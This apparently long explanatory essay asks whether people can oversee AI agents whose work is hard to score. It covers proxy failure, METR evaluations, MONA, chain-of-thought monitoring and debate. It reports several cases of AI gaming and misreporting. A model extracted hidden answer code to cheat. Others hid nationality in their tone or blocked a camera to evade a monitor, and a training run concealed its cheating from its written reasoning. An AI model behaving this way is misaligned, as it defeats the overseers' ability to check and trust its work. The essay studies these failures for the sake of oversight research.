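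2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, because a computer can try a huge number of strategies. It therefore speeds up progress on measurable goals more than on the rest.
3. Companies and governments will use this power by giving AI systems measurable proxies for what they want, and will let the systems make more and more of their decisions.
4. A proxy comes apart from what people wanted when powerful systems pursue it for long enough.
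5. People will correct the proxies for a while, but the job will become too complicated for human reasoning. They will then hand that job to AI systems too, and will have to train those systems on something measurable.

He concludes that easily measured goals will determine where society goes, and that human intentions will matter less and less. Law enforcement, for example, might at first reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but later suppress complaints and hide its failures. Investors might want their money to do some good, and be surrounded by advisers skilled at convincing them that it has. Most people would be getting richer for a time, well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the failure.

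This is a prediction about what happens if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was for researchers to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The first two steps are about what AI is good at, and the others are about how institutions will respond. Someone could accept that AI is far better at measurable tasks and still expect people to notice a bad proxy and stop using it.

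### Objections

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own meals, and told his wife to serve whatever diet the IBM computer produced. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

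Critics of Christiano's argument say that people normally try a new method on everything, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. Computers have done arithmetic for decades, for example, and people still care about love and justice, which computers can't calculate.

But Dantzig could read the menu before anyone ate, whereas an AI system that acts on its own may act before anyone can check its plan. His program's mistakes were also obvious. If it had chosen a tasty diet that damaged the heart over thirty years, he would have had no reason to reject it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, adds that Christiano assumes AI will be running a very large share of the economy, which has no precedent. History therefore gives us good reason to expect people to catch quick, obvious errors, but less reason to expect them to catch slow ones.

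Critics also asked why the damage wasn't already visible, given how widely companies were using machine learning by 2019. One common answer is social media. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to make users' views more extreme, because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. The mechanism is plausible, but Clarke presents it as Russell's claim and gives no measurement of how much it has changed anyone's views. The flattering GPT-4o update is better documented, but it also gives the critics some support, because OpenAI soon withdrew it.

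Another objection is that Christiano has no good reason to single out measurability. Machine learning has also needed large datasets and been weak at reasoning about cause and effect, and either weakness could make progress uneven in its own way. The usual reply is that better models will overcome those weaknesses, while a more capable model with the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively. This reply is reasonable, but models also learn from human writing, and may learn what people mean as well as what they reward.

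The most important objection came from a commenter on Christiano's post, who pointed out that human reasoning need not stay as weak as it is now. People could use AI to improve their own thinking, which would make them better at correcting bad proxies. Another commenter expected people with reasonably trustworthy AI to use it immediately to undo problems such as manipulation by click-maximising websites. However, improving someone's thinking is itself hard to measure, and it is the help Bob needs. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how good AI becomes at tasks that are hard to score.

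### Verifier's law

Wei claims that AI learns checkable tasks most easily, and he calls this *verifier's law*. He also makes the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable at checkable tasks than at others.

Google's AlphaEvolve shows why easy checking helps. It proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It suits problems where a program can immediately measure each attempt, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of a fixed size. Computers can also check mathematical proofs written in a suitable language. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several conjectures that had been open for decades, which is consistent with Wei's prediction.

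Wei's evidence that AI does badly on tasks that are hard to check is weaker. He points out that most of the tests researchers have proposed for AI are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a test that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks, but not that it does badly on others, because researchers have seldom measured its performance on those.

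*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it examined. Models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. However, all three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, and the paper acknowledges that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

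The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though a computer scores it too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained them for such conditions. Epoch had few early results to compare with, so it may have missed a change. Still, progress seems to accelerate only on tasks that attract developers' attention and are easy to check.

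### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

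METR also gave the models some tasks that require judgement. In one, they had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

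This is good evidence that the gap exists, because the same models that can complete several days' worth of programming cannot yet design a test that METR wants to use. It doesn't show that the gap is growing. METR measures progress in programming in hours and progress in test design in verbal grades, so nobody can say whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is more or less progress than a tenfold increase in time horizon.

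A count of useful designs can be a misleading measure of a model's judgement. Suppose a test is useful only if its designer gets ten separate decisions right. A model that gets each decision right 60% of the time will produce a useful test 0.6% of the time. At 80% per decision the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. A model could improve a great deal while producing almost nothing useful, and then seem to acquire judgement suddenly.

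METR's staff also had to judge the designs before seeing what each test would reveal about future models, so their verdict, though expert, is still immediate approval. There are few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

Even the measurements of checkable work are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The analysis also could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

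Models can also earn a score without doing the work it is meant to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task that was supposed to be easy to check, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

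The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from test scores, with what OpenAI and Google observe on their own staff's tasks. He calculates that the extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He thinks one reason is that tests favour clear-cut tasks. But real work can be messy and still have an easily measured result, so his figures don't isolate the effect of measurability.

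### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests the first half of Christiano's election example quite directly, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

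The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for talking to an AI system.

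The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

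These results support Christiano's view that AI will be very good at persuasion, but they don't quite confirm his explanation. The researchers took general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT and instructed them to use a strategy that had worked well in earlier experiments, so trial and error helped to choose the instructions. A campaign could go further and train a model directly on how much it changes people's minds.

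The immediate ratings also greatly overstated the lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This decline matters to a campaign that wants Bob's support for years, though perhaps not to one that reaches him the day before he votes.

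Helping Bob is harder to test. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were equally associated with the feeling that they had learned a lot. A developer who trained a model on answers to the question "How much did you learn?" might therefore reward false information as much as true. Accuracy would depend mainly on the developer, since the listeners couldn't enforce it.

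AI may still help people reach true beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, and one in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

An experiment on helping people needs a standard for what counts as help. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, where hindsight training led to better purchases, the standard was the customer's own requirement. Researchers have no similar way to check whether Bob should vote for Alice, but they can measure a change of opinion in a quarter of an hour. As a result, the evidence that AI persuades well is much stronger than any evidence on whether it helps people decide well.

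### Could people change course?

Even if the gap is growing, Christiano's conclusion follows only if people can't do much about it. Clarke tries to explain why they might be unable to. A police chief who gives up a biased but effective prediction system may see reported crime rise and lose his job. Companies that profit from a bad proxy can lobby against regulation. Critics will have only a vague sense that something is wrong, because the systems will be pursuing the official measures and those will all look good. People will also lose the skills they would need to take the work back, especially if medical and law schools have closed. AI systems may also resist changes that would lower their scores.

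The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that he expected people to get stuck mainly because of lost skills and resistance. He questioned the police example, because people who thought carefully about the long term might prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted the point but added that using such a system now could make it harder to abandon more dangerous ones later.

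Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars between them, but together they gave the British the means to dominate the country. Clarke also discusses climate change and the spread of farming. These cases show that sensible individual choices can add up to an irreversible loss, but not how often this happens, because Clarke chose cases in which it did. Clarke himself suggests looking for counterexamples, and an obvious candidate is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

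A less dramatic example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and decide officers' promotions. Clarke says that it made cities much safer at first, but that officers then began to leave crimes out of the records. At one point New York's reported crime had fallen by 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures come from a podcast and may be rough. If they are right, crime fell substantially while police pursued the proxy, but about half of the reported fall was false, and outsiders found this out because enough officers were honest about it.

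In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why it would be hard to take work back from AI systems. There might be nobody else who could do the work as efficiently, and people might not know it was going badly until the systems were powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI, in this way or any other, makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation.

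It is unclear how bad Christiano's scenario would be. The possibilities Clarke describes range from gradual human extinction to people living much better lives than today but having less say over the distant future than they might have had.

So far, people have caught and corrected the best-documented failures. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, and METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating. These corrections are consistent with Christiano's view, since he expects them to work for a while, but nothing yet shows that people are losing the ability to make them. Both failures were discovered quickly, so they are weak evidence that people would catch failures that emerge more slowly.

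## Can the principal judge how the work is done instead of its result?

A principal who can't wait for a result can still watch the work. The owner of the steel bridge can stand next to the painter and check that he scrapes off the old rust and lets each coat dry. *Process-based evaluation* means judging how an agent does the work, and *outcome-based evaluation* means judging what the work produces. Watching the method removes the feedback delay, because the owner learns today whether the painter prepared the steel properly, but it helps only if the owner knows what proper preparation is.

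In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) sorts jobs by whether the manager can measure the output and whether the manager understands how the work produces it. In his theory, each combination suits a different form of control.

| | The manager understands how the work produces the output | The manager doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is easy to measure | Check behaviour or output (the Apollo moon programme) | Check output (a fashion boutique) |
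| Output is hard to measure | Check behaviour (a tin-can factory) | Rely on shared values, kept up by ritual and ceremony (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can factory, the cans will be good if every worker and machine follows the right steps, even if nobody inspects them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the boutique's owner can count each buyer's sales and markdowns. Apollo's managers could have judged either the steps or the result. They had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step because a single failure would have been too damaging. The laboratory's managers can't use either method, since no set of rules leads to a breakthrough and the value of a discovery may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to become clear.

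A long feedback delay therefore moves a job from the top row to the bottom one, where judging the work depends on how well somebody understands the method. Laser eye surgery is fairly close to the tin-can factory, because another surgeon can check each step against accepted practice, but advice about whether to have the operation is closer to the laboratory.

### Prices, rules and shared values

Ouchi developed his ideas while working with the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had only 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers. A buyer asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered what he knew of their honesty and past performance, and chose one. He didn't have to study how they made the part, because competition between them set a fair price.

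The warehouse that stored these items employed about 1,400 people. Its foremen watched workers pick and pack orders, questioned them about their methods, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day. Ouchi concludes that prices need much less administration than rules. His headcounts are weak evidence for this, because packing boxes takes many workers however they are managed. Managers also made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing department (3 of 22) than of the warehouse (about 150 of 1,400).

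Prices and rules work poorly for much of what happens in a hospital, because good performance is hard to define and doctors and nurses work in teams, where nobody can isolate one person's contribution. Hospitals rely instead on long training that teaches values as well as skills, and a doctor's certificate is evidence of both. Ouchi calls a group that shares such values across many organisations a *profession*, and one within a single organisation a *clan*.

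A manager can tolerate employees whose aims differ from his own if he can measure their performance precisely; otherwise, their aims must be almost the same as his. Scientists' training takes so long because people usually acquire values more slowly than skills. Afterwards, rituals such as seminars and society meetings remind scientists what they should be trying to achieve, even when they can't tell whether they are achieving it.

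Ouchi admits that clans correct their mistakes slowly and can go badly wrong before they do. They also cope badly with staff turnover. Shared values guarantee effort but not skill. The New York physician presumably wanted his patients to recover, but he spread typhoid with his own hands.

Ceremonies can also become proxies. Ouchi counts writing journal articles among the rituals that sustain a laboratory's values, but Kerr describes professors who neglected their teaching because universities rewarded them for publishing. Ouchi's framework rests on examples and earlier theory, and he didn't test whether organisations that follow it do better.

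### Rating an AI model's steps

Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun argued for process-based AI in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), written for Ought. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers train a fully outcome-based system as a whole on its final results and let it find its own way to them. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps. Supervising steps makes it possible to use AI for work such as long-range forecasting, where no result is available to train on. One commenter thought it still plausible that people should spend their limited supervision time on specifying the outcome better.

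Uesato and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They found that training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, and needed less labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, either from people or from a reward model that imitated their feedback. The best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

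Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human ratings of individual solution steps and used them to train a reward model to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

Human ratings of steps are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate them automatically. One method completes a solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the final answer is right. The rating is a forecast of the outcome, so the method only works for someone who can check outcomes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had tried reward models that rate each step for its R1 model and abandoned them, partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct. It rewarded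 correct final answers instead.

That was a reasonable choice for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. Such problems belong in Ouchi's Apollo cell, where the manager can use whichever method is cheaper. The case for watching the process is strongest in the bottom row, but these experiments provide little evidence about that row because the researchers needed an answer key to compare the two methods.

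### One step at a time

Rating every step doesn't stop an agent from planning around the ratings. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for a whole task, so an agent can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove that incentive, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

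1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. Training makes that step more or less likely according to this estimate and any reward the step earns immediately.
4. The agent takes its next step, and nothing it earns there changes the score of the first one.

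In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ is again the weight of a reward one step later. Under MONA it learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step of the plan looks sensible to the overseer.

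Farquhar and colleagues first tested this on programming. A language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another, with ten times the weight, for the share of them that the program passed. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem.

Suppose the model's program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of an easy set, and both sets are correct. Under ordinary training, writing the thorough tests scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and writing the easy ones scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, writing either set scores 0.1, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy or thorough.

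The experiment had the same result. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass them. This model earned high scores, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned lower scores but wrote better programs.

In a second test, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them from the rewritten text alone. Another model read everything the first model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

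After ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that her narrow margin needed "careful consideration". Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers swapped nationalities. The swaps did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

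An accident suggests that the penalty did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers reversed its sign by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third test was a simple game in which the agent pushes blocks into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one block and then push both in. Each block adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so cheating scores higher unless it takes at least 100 extra moves. An agent that learned one step at a time, with accurate estimates from the overseer, pushed in a single block. Agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the estimates less accurate, the one-step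 agent became less reliable, but an agent trained over an intermediate horizon still did well without cheating.

These results show that MONA can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers designed all three tests to encourage cheating, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. In a further experiment, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders in a series of auctions to collude. The bidders explored collusion but didn't settle on it with either ordinary training or MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

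### What one-step training gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained ordinarily. Some of what it gives up is cheating, but some may be excellent work that nobody understands yet. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given the move a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

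The loss depends on the overseer's estimates. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the estimates are perfect. If the estimates reflect how well a particular expert would do from each position, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. It can therefore surpass its supervisors, but only by methods whose value they can see.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could usually detect and correct cheating. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because it selects for the misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect. This makes it unsuitable where even a few hidden failures would be intolerable.

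MONA also doesn't prevent a single answer from misleading the overseer. The estimate is still a form of immediate approval, so a chatbot can raise its score by falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues designed hindsight training for that problem, but Farquhar and colleagues think it creates another. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judgement of the rewritten application with the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent went back to conveying nationality through its tone because this influenced the copy's decision.

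The better choice depends on how much the agent can influence the outcome the principal will judge it on. Judging in hindsight suits the shop's chatbot, which can't change whether a television has 8K. But an agent that spends weeks on a project can influence the tests, the records and the people who will later assess it, so it is safer to judge each step by whether it makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the result. A single step can still mislead overseers, and Farquhar and colleagues would deal with that separately by giving them better help, such as breaking a hard judgement into parts.

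### Judging work that one can't do

This assumes that somebody can recognise a good step. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of overseers. The safest asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself, but this restricts the agent to plans that she could carry out. An overseer who asks only whether the step looks useful can allow more plans, since evaluating a plan is usually easier than making one. If she doesn't know, she can consult a research team or a prediction market, but she then has a principal-agent problem with them too. In the loan test, traders might notice the hint about nationality, correctly predict a high score, and never mention how the agent would get it.

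People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, points out that film critics assess camerawork without operating cameras, and wine critics rate vintages they couldn't make. It also takes seriously the worry that students who never write code won't be able to judge the code an AI writes for them.

In this framework, whether experience of doing the work matters depends on whether quality lies entirely in the finished product or also in how somebody made it, and on whether an evaluator can learn what to look for from others or only by doing the work. The paper therefore predicts that as AI takes over production, human judgement will decline in some fields and survive in others. People could keep their judgement by practising on simulations if the product alone is enough to judge quality, but would otherwise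 need documentation of the process. If neither is feasible, they should continue to do a modest amount of the work themselves.

The framework is plausible, though the paper's summary reports no data to support it. Work with delayed results will often need the documentation. Without it, a medical study that reports one striking result looks the same whether its author ran one analysis or ran twenty and discarded the rest, but the difference affects how likely the result is to hold up ten years later. However, the agent usually writes the documentation, and if it knows it will be judged on its process, it has a reason to make the process look good.

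### When the record becomes a target

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something like the foreman's view of the warehouse. The view is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. It can still be useful, because when a model plans to cheat, the plan often appears in its written reasoning.

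Google once penalised such admissions in training by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model that Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

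If cheating rose in line with the signs of it, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating in the other run, although it comes from only two small runs. Google has a policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and gives the accident as an example of why.

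A model's reasoning may become misleading even if it is left out of the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which models trained with the usual penalty for diverging from the original model learned to cheat while writing reasoning about how to solve the problem properly. One possible explanation is that the original model would have written such reasoning, so the penalty favoured it.

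Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that reward can encourage an agent to rationalise even when nobody scores its reasoning. The argument concerns agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 30% of the time if it obeys. Success adds 1 to its reward and getting caught subtracts 2. Breaking the rule then earns more on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. At first, a monitor that catches half of all violations makes obeying more rewarding, but if the agent learns to hide violations and the monitor catches only a fifth, training will reward breaking the rule. More training can therefore make such an agent less safe. Reasoning that treats the rule as an obstacle also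 leads to more reward than reasoning about the rule's purpose.

Like Ouchi's laboratory manager, a developer who can trust neither the results nor the record has to rely on the agent's values. Developers do try to train values into their models, but this may work less well than the years doctors spend among colleagues who share their values. Baum warns that an AI agent may learn to tell training on values from training on tasks, and respect safety rules only during the training on values.

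Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes preparations for a time when its researchers can no longer monitor models through their written reasoning. They expect to rely next on *AI control*, which means monitoring and restricting what models do so that even a model with bad aims can do little damage. Such restrictions can stop an agent from deleting files or stealing data, but they can't show whether its ten-year plan is good.

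## Can a judgement too hard to make be built from easier ones?

A patient who can't tell which of two opinions on eye surgery is better may still be able to check whether a clinical trial mentions a particular side effect. *Factored evaluation*, Ought's proposal for open-ended tasks, combines small checks like this one into a verdict on the hard question.

1. A judge receives a hard question and two rival answers from experts.
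2. If the judge can't tell which answer is better, he asks a sub-question that would help him decide.
3. Experts give rival answers to the sub-question, and a judge chooses between them in the same way, with further sub-questions if necessary.
4. The questions get easier until a judge can check an answer directly. The results then pass back up to the original question, and the experts whose answers win earn the reward.

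Ought breaks the surgery question into three levels. The top level is the two experts' opposing recommendations. The patient can't choose between them, so he asks which factors to consider. One expert's list begins with appearance and effectiveness, and another's with fraud and mutations. If he can't judge the lists either, he asks which factors appear in the ten most relevant posts on the discussion site Reddit, and which in the latest clinical trial. He can read the posts and the trial himself, see which experts reported them accurately, and use those experts' answers to choose between the two lists. Further sub-questions cover how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and what decision follows.

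The patient can now catch an expert who misreports the trial, so an expert who cares only about his score has a reason to report it accurately. Once the patient can rely on answers at the bottom level, he can use them to reward honest answers one level up.

### Ought's experiments

AI systems couldn't yet answer such questions in 2019, so Ought tested the idea on people. The researchers gave the experts a text that the judge had not read, to imitate the gap in knowledge between patient and surgeon. One text was the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. Stuhlmüller explained that one expert was told to be accurate and honest, while the other had to trick the judge with a plausible-sounding answer that any reader of the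 article would know was wrong.

In the demonstration, one expert said that the presenters of the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat out of pykrete. The judge asked how strong this argument was, and eventually whether the presenters had doubted that the idea would work at full size. One expert quoted a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quoted a passage saying that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The judge could easily see which quotation answered his question, even though he knew almost nothing about the project.

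Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a stricter version that used album reviews. Each judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, each of which went to a different judge. The experts could mislead the judges about anything except the wording and position of quotations. Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably. Participants struggled to find good strategies, and the sub-questions multiplied. One attempt ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict, with 42 sub-questions and 195 separate assignments for 22 people.

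Ought (2020) then simplified the task by having experts write complete arguments in advance. One expert read a film review and made a claim about it, with supporting sub-claims and quotations, and another added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the rest. A claim passed only if the participants' combined judgement was that every step was probably valid.

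Participants who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, participants accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69% of the time. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, and someone who called every claim false would have scored 51%. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive.

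One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Various remarks in the review made this clear, but no short quotation did, so the opposing expert had trouble showing the judges what was wrong.

The organisation later moved from such experiments to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, staff explained that when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or they had chosen the wrong task. Their findings also seemed unlikely to hold for other tasks. With Elicit, they could work on real questions, such as whether a medical study was double-blind. They could divide that question into whether the participants knew which group they were in, whether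 the researchers knew, and whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. About 10,000 people were using Elicit each month, which is good evidence that researchers found it useful. But monthly use is itself a quick measure, and it can't show whether dividing the questions made the answers more accurate.

### Letting an opponent choose what to contest

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a variant called *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. When one system divides its argument into sub-claims, the other chooses which to contest.

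*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first goes through the calculation step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version. The judge only has to check which version the company uses, not the rest of the program.

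If each claim in an argument rests on ten sub-claims, there are 10,000 claims four levels down, but a debate follows a single path, so the judge checks only one of them. Ought had adopted a similar rule to stop its experiments from growing, and had the two experts agree to explore a single path. In theory, a judge with limited abilities can use debate to decide questions far harder than he could answer alone. However, the original proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, and so could always find the false claim if there was one.

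### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. This is a low standard, because few people would consult an adviser whose answer was chosen at random. In many of those experiments, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped less, or not at all, when the judge had all the material.

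*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. The experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. Groups of judges who used weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

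Debate helped these judges, but individuals still did only a little better than chance. Each experiment had roughly a hundred people, so the margin of error on the 57.6% figure is about ten percentage points either way, a range that includes 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports similar results for claims about COVID-19, with people's accuracy rising by 6.9% with debate and falling by 1.3% with consultancy.

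In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

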